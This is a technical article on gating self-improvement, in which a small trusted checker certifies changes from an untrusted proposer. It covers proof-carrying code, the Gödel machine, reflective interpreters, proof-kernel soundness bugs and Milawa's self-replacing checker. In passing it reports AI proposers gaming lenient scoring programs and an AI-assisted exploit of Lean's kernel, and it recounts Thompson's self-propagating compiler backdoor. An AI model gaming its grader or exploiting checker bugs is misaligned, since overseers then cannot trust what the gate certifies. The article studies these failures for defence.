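# Gating self-improvement: how a trusted checker can certify changes proposed by an untrusted source

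## The proposer, the gate and the evidence between them

Self-improvement means that a system helps change its own code, prompts, tools or rules and then runs with those changes. A bad change can do more harm here than in ordinary software because it may damage the parts that would have caught the next one. One way to contain this risk is to have an untrusted *proposer* suggest changes and a small trusted procedure, the *gate*, decide which ones the system adopts. The proposer can be a language model, a search program or a person, and it doesn't need to be trusted.

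In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the computer scientist Nada Amin (2026) describes a general form of this arrangement with three parts. The substrate is the system being changed, such as an interpreter or a set of logical rules. The gate is ideally a small, mechanical checker, such as a type checker or a proof checker. The proposer submits a change to the gate, along with evidence for it in the form the gate requires. This evidence is often called a *certificate*.

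This division of labour goes back at least to LCF, a proof-building program that Robin Milner described in 1972. In LCF, untrusted code produced evidence and a small core checked it. Self-modifying programs had no such check. Researchers tried and failed to reason about languages that let a program rewrite its own interpreter, and they turned to more restricted techniques. Amin thinks the problem is worth revisiting because proof checkers can now handle large programs and language models can write a change and its proof together.

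Suppose a proposer submits a faster version of a program's list-sorting routine. The routine in use is the *incumbent* and the submitted version is the *candidate*. Google DeepMind (2023) describes a real example, AlphaDev, a search program that builds sorting routines one instruction at a time and is rewarded for correct output and speed. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026) recounts that some of these routines went into LLVM libc++, a C++ standard library. It describes systems like AlphaDev as working with "a learned proposal distribution, not with a learned definition of correctness".

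Amin lists six properties by which instances of the pattern differ.

| Property | What it settles | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | What kind of system undergoes change | The program that contains the routine |
| Modification | What kind of change the gate rules on | Replacement of one function |
| Evidence | What the gate examines | Test results, or a proof |
| Policy | The condition each single change must meet | The new routine sorts every list correctly |
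| Guarantee | What holds after any number of accepted changes | The program always sorts correctly |
| Reflective depth | Whether the system can also change its gate | It cannot |

A policy governs a single change, while a guarantee describes the system after many changes. Under a policy of "at most 1% slower than the incumbent", a hundred accepted changes can make the program take about 2.7 times as long to run, even though each change met the policy. A fixed gate is the simple case of reflective depth. Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters in which each gate can itself be changed through the gate one level up.

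### Why the proposer can be arbitrarily bad

A short induction carries a policy over into a guarantee. Let S₀ be the first version of the system, S₁ the next, and so on, and let P be the property that matters, here "sorts every list correctly". The argument needs three premises:

- Start: S₀ has P.
- Preservation: if the incumbent has P and the gate accepts a candidate, the candidate has P.
- No bypass: the system changes only when the gate accepts a candidate.

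It follows by induction that every version has P. S₀ has P by the start premise. If Sₙ has P, then Sₙ₊₁ does too, because by the no-bypass premise only a candidate that the gate accepted can replace Sₙ, and by preservation that candidate has P. None of the premises is about the proposer, so even if it submits only useless candidates, the program will still sort correctly, though it won't get any faster.

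Each premise can fail in practice. The start premise failed for TimSort. Tim Peters designed it for Python in 2002, and it later became the default sorting routine in Java and Android. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove Java's version correct and found that it could crash. A gate that only compared candidates with Java's version could have let the flaw persist from one version to the next. The preservation premise fails for the 1% rule above if P is "no slower than the first version".

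Whether the no-bypass premise holds depends on how the system is engineered. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that may rewrite its own prompts, tools and working notes. The scoring programs, the hidden test data and the gate sit in a separate part, the kernel, which the agent cannot write to. Ganesan's rule is that anything the agent could use to alter its own grade belongs in the kernel.

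The induction also limits the choice of P, because it assumes that a version which has P keeps it until that version is replaced. A routine that sorts every list correctly will continue to do so, but the fastest routine available can lose that status without changing, because a faster one can appear elsewhere.

Amin has published versions of the induction in which a computer checks every step. The simplest is *reviser*, where the substrate is a list of beliefs and P is consistency, meaning that no statement appears on the list together with its negation. The starting list is consistent, and each admitted rule for revising beliefs comes with a proof that it preserves consistency. The main theorem is that the list is therefore consistent at every stage. One demonstration starts with the single belief that the earth is flat, a list that is consistent even though the belief is false. The gate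 protects only P, so the choice of P matters a great deal. A companion program, *climber*, applies the same reasoning to a growing set of logical axioms, with truth in place of consistency.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, prove the matching result for a system's actions rather than changes to the system. One of their test cases is a household battery that must charge or discharge each hour within hard limits. An untrusted source D drafts several actions ahead. A trusted verifier simulates the draft and stops at the first action that would break a limit, and a quick estimate of future cost cuts off stretches that are safe but wasteful. The controller executes the longest stretch that passes both checks. If nothing passes, it calls a slow but reliable trusted solver.

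Their Assumption 1 is that the solver can always offer a feasible action, meaning one that the verifier admits. Assumption 3 places no condition on D. Proposition 1 then states that every action the controller applies is feasible, for any D. The proof is that a drafted action runs only if the verifier admits it, and if the verifier admits none, the solver's action runs after the same check.

Assumption 1 has no counterpart in the induction for self-changes. A system that rejects a change to itself can keep running the incumbent version, whereas a battery controller has to act every hour and needs a safe fallback action.

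Proposition 2 shows why the verifier must be exact. Suppose a learned score with errors of up to ε replaced it, and actions counted as feasible if they scored at least θ. An infeasible action whose true score is less than ε below θ could then receive an estimate above θ, and the controller would execute it. The cost estimate can be arbitrarily inaccurate without endangering safety, because the proof of Proposition 1 does not use it.

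The experiments agree with the propositions. Executed directly, drafts from a language model with 12 billion parameters broke the battery's limits in 98% of episodes, but the verifier let none of these violations through. It also let none through from five other language models, or from an adversary that had full knowledge of the verifier and re-planned at every step to cause a breach. The adversary only sent the controller back to the solver every time, so its drafts saved no work. As drafts ranged from random to near-perfect, the share of solver calls avoided rose from 24% to 90%, with no violations. These zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the verifier in the main trials simulates exactly the dynamics that the experiment then runs, so the proof already predicts zero. A real battery departs from its model. When Zhou and colleagues gave the verifier noisy estimates of the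 next state, within fixed bounds, it rejected more drafts but still let no violation through.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and *complete* if it never rejects a change that has it. The induction uses only soundness, so it holds even for a gate that rejects every change. Such a gate is sound but useless, because the slow sorting routine is never replaced.

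The same degenerate case appears in *lean-emerald*, Amin's compact machine-checked model of a self-modifying interpreter. Its gate takes a list of approved changes, each with a proof attached, and the main theorem holds for any such list. This includes the empty list, which produces a gate equal to the one named `rejectAll` in the code. At the other extreme, a gate that accepts everything is complete but worthless. Useful gates lie between these extremes, and for most interesting properties of programs no automatic gate can be both sound and complete.

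The verifier that accompanies djbsort, a library of fast sorting code, is incomplete. It relies on the routine having a particular merging structure, so it does not certify correct routines with other structures. It certifies routines for one array size at a time, and takes about 143 seconds for arrays of 1,024 elements.

A gate can also end up rejecting everything by accident. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) assembles 43 software projects in which AI agents must write both code and proofs. Two of the specifications for a text decoder contradicted each other over how to treat the equals sign, so no program could have satisfied both. Human reviewers had missed the contradiction, which an AI agent found by proving it.

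The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the sorting routine, it includes the written definition of "sorted correctly", the checker, the compiler that turns the checked source into a running program, and the file permissions that keep the proposer away from the live copy. It is usually larger than people expect. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent had written the scoring program itself with the direction of the score reversed, and none of the checks caught the error. A second checker helps only to the extent that its faults are independent of the first one's. According to the Lean project's page on lean4lean, an alternative checker for proofs in the Lean language, lean4lean derives directly from the original checker and likely shares some of its bugs.

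### A thousand tests, a check on every output, or a proof

Suppose the gate runs the candidate routine on 1,000 random lists and every output is correct. A routine that fails on a fraction p of such lists passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, so one that fails on one list in a thousand passes 37% of the time, and one that fails on one in a million almost always passes. At 95% confidence, 1,000 correct outputs support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If a server calls the routine a million times an hour, that rate still allows about 3,000 failures an hour.

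The figure also holds only for lists like those in the test, and only if the proposer could not tailor the routine to them. Ganesan reports that proposers gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one iteration.

Testing can miss serious bugs, as the sorting routine TimSort shows. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, keeps their lengths on a stack, and merges stretches as it goes. Each length on the stack should exceed the sum of the two above it. Lengths then grow so fast towards the bottom that a short stack suffices even for an enormous list. But the code enforced this rule by checking only the top three lengths. de Gouw and colleagues give the counterexample 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, listed from bottom to top. The code merges 25 and 20 into 45, then stops because 80 exceeds 45 + 30, although 120 does not exceed 80 + 45. With enough such violations,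 the stack overflows. Java had reserved 40 places, and a specially constructed list of 67,108,864 elements needed 41.

A random test was unlikely to produce that list, and de Gouw and de Boer estimated that the routine was by then running on billions of devices. The flaw was discovered because an attempted proof failed. Python then repaired the rule itself, adopting a form that de Gouw and colleagues had shown, with a machine-checked proof, never overflows the stack. Java enlarged the stack without such a proof. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) showed that the enlarged stack was still too small by constructing an input that needed 50 places when the stack had 49. OpenJDK's bug record for this second failure, *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, lists a further repair.

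Tests amount to a proof when they cover every case. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three elements was tested on all combinations of three-element sequences, which is feasible because a routine that only compares and moves items has just thirteen different orderings to handle, ties included. Larger cases can rely on a classical theorem that a sorting network, meaning a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, sorts every input if it sorts every input made up of zeros and ones. One of Ganesan's runs checked a 31-item network on all 2³¹ such inputs, about two billion. Neither result extends to lists of arbitrary length.

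Another approach is to check each output as it appears instead of examining the routine. Reading through the list once shows whether it is in order, and comparing the count of each distinct item with the input shows whether the items are the same. If both checks succeed, the output is right for this input, regardless of how the candidate works or who wrote it. If either fails, the program runs the incumbent on the same list, much as the battery controller turns to its solver. Checking takes extra time on every list for as long as the candidate stays in use, which reduces the speed advantage that was the reason for choosing it. Success on one call is also no evidence about the next, and because the checks look only at the output, they would always accept a routine that sorts correctly but also deletes a file.

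A proof covers all inputs at once. For a sorting routine, it usually shows that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning the same items rearranged. Without the second condition, a routine that always returned an empty list would qualify. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for the repaired TimSort took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them by hand, and it established only that the routine finishes without crashing, not that it sorts.

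Proofs now take much less human effort to write. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) had AI agents produce more than 100,000 lines of code, specifications and proofs for about 50 textbook algorithms, without writing a line by hand. Merge sort, heapsort and quicksort all have machine-checked proofs of both halves of the statement. People still have to read about 5,000 lines of specification to know what the agents proved, which Swamy regards as perhaps the most important open problem in the area.

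A proof guarantees only what the specification covers. In one project set by Ye and colleagues, the existing code searched a sorted list by repeated halving, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved only 24 of the 49 specifications about it. When allowed to write its own code, the model used an item-by-item scan and a simpler sort, and proved all 49. The simpler sort takes a number of steps proportional to n² for n items, where the original needed n log n. For a million items, that is roughly 50,000 times as many steps. The slower code could still meet every specification because they covered only what the container returns, not how long it takes.

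A proof of correctness doesn't show that the new routine is faster, which is a problem when speed is the reason for the proposal. One remedy is to prove a bound on the running time as well. Swamy's agents did this for merge sort and heapsort by threading a step counter through the code, though a person then has to check which operations the counter counts. The other remedy is to time the candidate. This has all the limits of testing, but a mistake about speed does less harm than a mistake about correctness.

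The proposer must also be unable to change what it has to prove. Ye and colleagues' grading program puts only the passages the agent was allowed to write into a fresh copy of the project, so edits to the specifications have no effect. It also rejects proofs that depend on axioms the agent has added.

### From acceptance to adoption

The gate tests the candidate in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the candidate can read, change or reach. Ganesan's local sandboxes have no network connection and contain neither the kernel's files nor the hidden test data. After the check, the gate issues a *receipt*, a tamper-evident record of the exact version it checked, how it checked it, and the result. The installer compares the file with the receipt so that nobody can substitute another routine between the check and installation.

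In a *shadow run*, the candidate receives the same live lists as the incumbent, but users get only the incumbent's output. This provides timings on real traffic without exposing users to wrong answers from the candidate.

The *promotion rule*, fixed in advance, specifies what evidence the candidate needs to replace the incumbent. For the sorting routine, it might require a valid proof and a shadow run at least 10% faster. Ganesan's rule allows a drop in score of at most 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks and a cost of at most 1.5 times the incumbent's, and it sends any gain above 0.3 to a human for review. The one time the agent tried to adopt a playbook of lessons it had written for itself, the rule rejected the change because of its cost. But the cost limit is relative to the current incumbent, so five successive changes at the limit would multiply the cost by about 7.6.

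*Rollback* restores an earlier version after the gate has accepted a bad change. It brings back the old sorting routine but does not repair the lists that the bad one scrambled.

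## Changes that carry their own proof

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to memory, so a faulty program running inside it can bring down the whole machine. Some programs nevertheless run much faster there. One example is a packet filter, a short routine that examines each packet arriving from the network and decides whether a particular application wants it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel accept such a routine from anyone, trusted or not, who attaches a proof that it is safe. They named the combination proof-carrying code. The procedure has four steps:

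1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards (so that it always finishes), and must leave certain of the processor's registers alone.
2. A fixed procedure turns the filter's machine code into a proof obligation, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that no instruction breaks the policy.
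3. The filter's author proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that formula. If it does, the filter runs with no further checks.

Necula and Lee show how the formula arises with a small example. Suppose the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag at address a and a data word at address a + 8. A visiting routine may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The routine can therefore rely on this precondition:

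can-read(a) and can-read(a + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then can-write(a + 8))

The routine reads both words, adds 1 to the data, and writes the result back unless the tag is zero. The procedure that generates the proof obligation works backwards from the routine's last instruction. The write requires can-write(a + 8). The jump that skips the write when the tag is zero weakens this to "if tag ≠ 0, then can-write(a + 8)". The two reads add can-read(a) and can-read(a + 8). The author must prove that the precondition implies all of these conditions for every address and every content of memory, which it does. Without the jump, the author would have to prove can-write(a + 8) whatever the tag, and no valid proof would exist because that doesn't follow from the precondition.

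Because the kernel derives the formula itself, an attacker can't get unsafe code accepted by tampering with the package in transit. Altered code usually yields a different formula, which the original proof doesn't prove, so the kernel rejects it. If the altered package still passes, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature, by contrast, would show only who produced the code.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time. Each size in the table covers the code, the proof and a symbol table.

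| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size in bytes | Checking time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. The checker was about five pages of C.

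On a trace of 200,000 real packets, the filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the standard Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter and checks every memory access at run time. Most of that gain came from running machine code directly. Compared with machine code that had memory checks inserted, the filters were only about 25% faster, and the TCP filter had to process 28,000 packets before the time it saved made up for the time spent checking its proof. That was about half a minute of traffic on the measured network.

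None of the four filters contains a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass, and the prover could not find invariants by itself. Necula and Lee therefore wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. They considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs for general programs.

Milner's LCF provers had already confined trust to a small core two decades earlier. In Edinburgh LCF, the version from the later 1970s, a theorem is a value of a protected data type, and only the functions that implement the logic's inference rules can create such values. All other code has to call those functions, so it may fail to find a proof but can't create a theorem without one. The proof assistant Isabelle also has a protected theorem type, as Amin notes, whereas Lean and Rocq check a proof that has been written out in full. Necula and Lee needed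 a written proof because one party had to send it to another. The trusted core of a proof assistant is called its *proof kernel*, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

### The Gödel machine

Necula and Lee's policy covers safety but not usefulness, so a packet filter that rejected every packet would satisfy it. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

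The machine divides its time between two programs. One acts in the environment and collects rewards. The other, the proof searcher, works through possible proofs from a fixed set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, including how long each instruction takes, the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define the utility of a state s at time t as the expected sum of rewards r from then until the end of the machine's life, T:

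u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Before the machine switches to a new program, the searcher has to prove that, at some specified moment t₁ in the near future,

u(state at t₁ if the machine switches) > u(state at t₁ if it does not switch).

The right-hand side extends the proof to the machine's future search. A machine that doesn't switch keeps running its old software, including the proof searcher, which may find a better rewrite later. The theorem therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting.

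Suppose the current program would earn 100 without any further rewrites, but continued searching would soon find a rewrite that raises the total to 130. A proposed rewrite earns 110 but deletes the proof searcher. The inequality fails because 110 is less than 130, even though 110 is more than the current program would earn unchanged. If the proposed rewrite kept the searcher, gains from later discoveries would count toward its total, and it might pass.

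Schmidhuber called any switch that meets this condition globally optimal, by which he meant only that, given the axioms, switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The new program may not be the best possible one, and there is no guaranteed limit on how long it will take to find the first proof. A switch can also replace the software that searches for proofs and checks them.

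Such a proof is very hard to obtain for a system that learns from data. For example, a proposal might be to retrain a neural network with a different learning rate. The machine can compute exactly how the retrained network performs on stored examples, so it can easily prove claims about those examples. But the theorem concerns future rewards, which depend on examples the machine has not seen, and axioms that cover only the hardware and the stored data imply nothing about those rewards. The designers could add an axiom about how future data will resemble past data, but the theorem would then be only as reliable as that assumption.

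The value of not switching is also hard to calculate, because the machine must reason about what its own searcher would go on to discover, and often there may be no faster way to do that than to run the search. Some real improvements also can't be proved from the machine's axioms, however long it searches.

### Teaching an interpreter to multiply

Amin's reflective tower requires a much weaker theorem than the Gödel machine does. A change to the tower must preserve every existing result, but it need not be an improvement.

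An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In the tower, the user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, and the interpreter that runs level 1 is at level 2. The programs are in a variety of Lisp, which puts the function first inside the brackets, so (+ 1 2) adds 1 and 2 to give 3. Likewise, (2 3 4) applies the number 2 to 3 and 4, which ordinarily makes no sense because 2 is not a function.

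Level 1 keeps its rule for applying functions in a memory cell named base-apply, and a program at level 0 can ask to overwrite that cell. In Amin's example, the new rule treats a number in first position as an instruction to multiply:

- If f is a number, new-apply(f, arguments) is f times the product of the arguments.
- Otherwise, new-apply(f, arguments) is whatever old-apply(f, arguments) gives.

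Under the new rule, (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate admits the change because it comes with a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a *conservative extension* of the old one, meaning that every expression that had a value before has the same value now. For a single application, the proof shows that if old-apply(f, arguments) gives v, then new-apply(f, arguments) also gives v. If f is a number, the old rule gave no value, so there is nothing to preserve. Otherwise, the new rule calls the old one, so the results agree.

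Whole programs need more care because a program can return a function, which carries the variables it was defined with. A function built under the new rule may carry that rule, so it may not be identical to its old counterpart. Amin therefore proves that the old and new results correspond. Two functions correspond when the variables they carry correspond. The technique comes from CakeML, a verified compiler.

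The gate rejects a wrapper that would double every numeric result. With the wrapper in place, (+ 1 2) would give 6 instead of 3, and this counterexample makes the required theorem false. No valid proof can exist, so the proof kernel rejects the proposal before it reaches the running system. The gate does not need to find the counterexample, because it rejects any change that arrives without a valid proof, including harmless changes for which the proposer could not find a proof.

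If each version is a conservative extension of the one before it, the latest version keeps every result of the first, however many changes are made. By contrast, a rule that each change may slow the system by at most 1% still allows a large total slowdown after many changes.

The policy also preserves mistakes. If the original interpreter had given 4 for (+ 1 2), the gate would reject the correction for the same reason that it rejects the doubling wrapper. The multiplication rule passes only because a failed expression counts as having no value. A program that applied a number as a function and relied on the resulting error would behave differently after the change.

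### Whether models make proofs cheap enough

Until recently, people had to write most of a large proof themselves. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. That would be too slow for a self-improving system that changed its code every day and needed a proof for each change.

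Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would remove this obstacle. Invented nonsense does no harm when a model writes proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Progress was slow at first. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, which charts leading models up to April 2026, puts the gap between their rates of passing tests and completing proofs at 75 to 95%.

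Six months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a far larger effort. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem and had its AI model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail.

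Claude turned the existing fuzz tests, which call a library on one input at a time, into theorems that cover every input up to a fixed size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for inputs under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. Rocq checked the proofs, which are too long for a person to review.

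Where the code had a bug, the theorem was false and could not be proved. Claude then repaired the code and proved the theorem for the new version, acting as a proposer that submits a change with its certificate. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, lists several bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

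The property is close to the one Necula and Lee proved in 1996, and both proofs are about machine code, so the compiler does not need to be trusted. The main difference is scale. Their longest filter had 47 instructions and no loops, while these are real libraries, with loops whose invariants nobody wrote by hand. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long.

РБК-Украина reports that the guarantee covers only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a family of processors, in a simulated Linux environment. The proof doesn't cover the same library compiled for a laptop with a different processor, because that is a different program.

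Very large proofs also take a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that, for one such proof, a team of Claude agents took just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which models write. A gate for small daily changes would need much shorter proofs, or would have to reuse most of the previous proof.

The human labour of writing proofs no longer rules out a proof gate for safety properties of ordinary code. Easier proving helps the Gödel machine much less, because its searcher lacks premises about future data and a better prover can't supply them.

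As proofs become easier to produce, the correctness of the proof kernel also matters more. Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple arithmetic rule, and Lean accepted it. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It exploited a fault in how Lean's kernel handled one kind of recursive data definition, which made it possible to prove any statement. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

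A second checker, nanoda, had not helped. It was independent and did not share Lean's bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar's proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. The usual case for cross-checking, made in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Cross-checking therefore works well against accidental errors, but less well against a proposer that looks for a bug in each checker.

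The same kind of search can strengthen the kernel if its developers do it first. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records fixes for three more soundness bugs, all found by adversarial testing with AI.

### The specification problem

In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes a problem that even a perfect checker doesn't solve. Someone has to specify how an application should behave before anyone can verify it, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

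*Who Watches the Watchers* gives a good example in lean-zip, a data-compression program written and verified in Lean. One of the program's main theorems is that for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. It also doesn't cover files produced by other programs, which are the files an attacker would send.

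A Claude agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let an attacker disable the program. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The runtime is part of the trusted base.

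An experiment at Anthropic suggests that correctness proofs depend heavily on having the right specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs containing 21 known logic bugs, each a violation of some rule the program should follow. The model's informal correctness proofs exposed 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. The comparison probably overstates the value of a specification, because the researchers supplied the specific rule each bug broke, which hinted at where to look in a way that an ordinary specification would not.

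Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is far quicker and easier than writing a proof. Swamy's project partly supports this, since specifications make up only about a twentieth of it. But an error in a specification does more damage than an error in a proof, which the checker would catch.

Another reply is to prove only general properties that hardly anyone disputes, such as that the program does not crash. This property needs little rewriting from one library to the next, which is partly why Anthropic could cover 123 of them. But proofs of such properties miss logic bugs. Help Net Security reports that, in tests separate from the 21-bug experiment, Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in the firmware-update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let it run unverified firmware. A program can do that without crashing, and it is the worst kind of failure for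 a gate because the change bypasses the check altogether.

In mathematics, there is often an independent statement to compare the proved one with. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a tool to confirm that the statement Claude had proved was the same as the one in Mathlib, the standard Lean library of mathematics. Software rarely has an agreed statement like this, but a prover that takes little compute can still help test a specification. If it can prove that a useless program, such as the compressor that does nothing, meets the specification, the specification is too weak.

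Theorem's *lf-lean* instead derives the specification from existing code. Its tool, rocq-dove, reads a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. A model then writes both the translation and the proof. The project took two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem argues that the approach extends well beyond translation, because much of the work on a large program is restructuring that should not change its behaviour.

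A specification derived from the incumbent suits a gate for self-improvement when the candidate is supposed to do the same job faster, as with a sorting routine. But it carries over the incumbent's mistakes and can't describe behaviour the incumbent never had. The conservative-extension proof for Amin's multiplication rule has the same limit. It covers only expressions that already had a value, so it would also have held for a rule under which (2 3 4) gives 25 instead of 24.

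## Letting a system replace its own checker

A faulty sorting routine gives wrong answers until someone replaces it, but a faulty gate can also approve a faulty successor, which can then approve more bad changes. The induction behind the gate's guarantee relies on any accepted candidate having the property P if the incumbent has it. Once the gate itself can change, that holds only if P includes the soundness of whichever gate is in use. Soundness covers every change the gate will ever accept, so it is harder to prove than the correctness of one sorting routine.

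An attack on compilers that Ken Thompson described in 1984 shows how such a fault can persist. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) retells it. An attacker edits a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program. A second edit makes the compiler insert both edits whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds and installs this version, then restores the original source. From then on, every compiler built with the installed one passes on the backdoor, even though no source code contains a trace of it.

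*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) compares two designs for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. In the simpler design, each update needs a proof that it is safe until the next update. A simple text comparison confirms that the update mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged, so the designers have to establish the checker's soundness only once. The other design lets updates alter the checker, as the Gödel machine does. The proof for an update must then cover everything the altered checker will later let through.

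### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa is a theorem prover whose checker can be replaced while the prover is in use. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) compares using a prover to verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" Milawa therefore starts with Level 1, a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of its logic. People can read Level 1 and convince themselves that it is right. The core program around it has 1,700 lines of Lisp, according to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015).

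A command called SWITCH installs a new checker on one condition. The current checker must first accept a proof of the new one's *fidelity*:

Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, a Level 1 proof of φ exists.

For example, Level 2 has a rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it has the axiom "not A, or A" and a rule called Cut, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". If C is A, Cut gives "B or A", so two Level 1 steps give the same result as the new rule. Davis wrote a function that produces those two steps for any A and B, and proved that its output is always a valid proof of the right formula. Similar functions exist for the other new rules. By induction over the steps of a proof, every Level 2 proof can then be expanded into a Level 1 proof. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to carry out the expansion, because Davis has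 proved that the longer proof exists.

A checker that could infer "A" from "A or B" would fail this test. It could "prove" a false A from a true B, but a sound Level 1 cannot prove a false statement.

The higher levels make proofs much shorter. One Level 2 rule replaces 126 primitive steps. The table shows the effect on the proof of a single theorem, with sizes in millions of the linked pairs Lisp uses to store data.

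| Level | What it adds | Proof size | Checking time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive steps only | 3,681 | 11,440 |
| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 441 | 2,968 |
| 4 | Groundwork for splitting cases and rewriting | 62 | 433 |
| 8 | Recorded chains of rewriting as single steps | 76 | 50 |
| 11 | Whole proof strategies as single steps | 0.8 | 12.6 |

Davis could not go directly from Level 1 to Level 11 because the Level 1 proof of Level 11's fidelity was too large to construct. Even one lemma, about the prover's evaluator, exhausted a machine with 32 GB of memory. Davis instead proved Level 2's fidelity in Level 1, Level 3's in Level 2, and so on up to Level 11. The sequence contains 13,563 theorems, whose proofs take up about 8.4 GB on disk. Eleven combinations of computer and Lisp system checked all of it, taking between 19 hours and 13 days. Other combinations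 crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

Milawa's own automated prover found these proofs before anyone had reason to trust it. The prover was an untrusted proposer, so the checker already in place had to accept each proof.

The sequence shows that Level 11 is as trustworthy as Level 1, so Level 1 needs its own justification. Davis and Myreen provided one using a separate theorem prover called HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the core program follows the logic, and that a purpose-built Lisp runtime executes the program correctly in x86 machine code. Their final theorem states that Milawa never proves a false statement, however anyone uses SWITCH. The trusted base still includes HOL4, the model of the processor, the hardware and a 200-line C program that starts the runtime.

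Verifying a checker down to machine code closes a gap. *Metamath Zero* (2019) recounts that John Harrison verified the core of the prover HOL Light in 2006 but not OCaml, the language it runs in. OCaml let programs alter existing strings, which someone could use to make HOL Light accept a false theorem.

Requiring fidelity from a replacement checker rules out any gain in logical strength, because whatever Level 11 can prove already has a Level 1 proof. Fidelity also permits a checker that rejects everything, since it never accepts a proof without a Level 1 counterpart. Installing one would stop Milawa from accepting any more theorems or replacement checkers. Davis avoided this by having each level accept all the steps of the levels below, but SWITCH does not require that.

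### Löb's theorem

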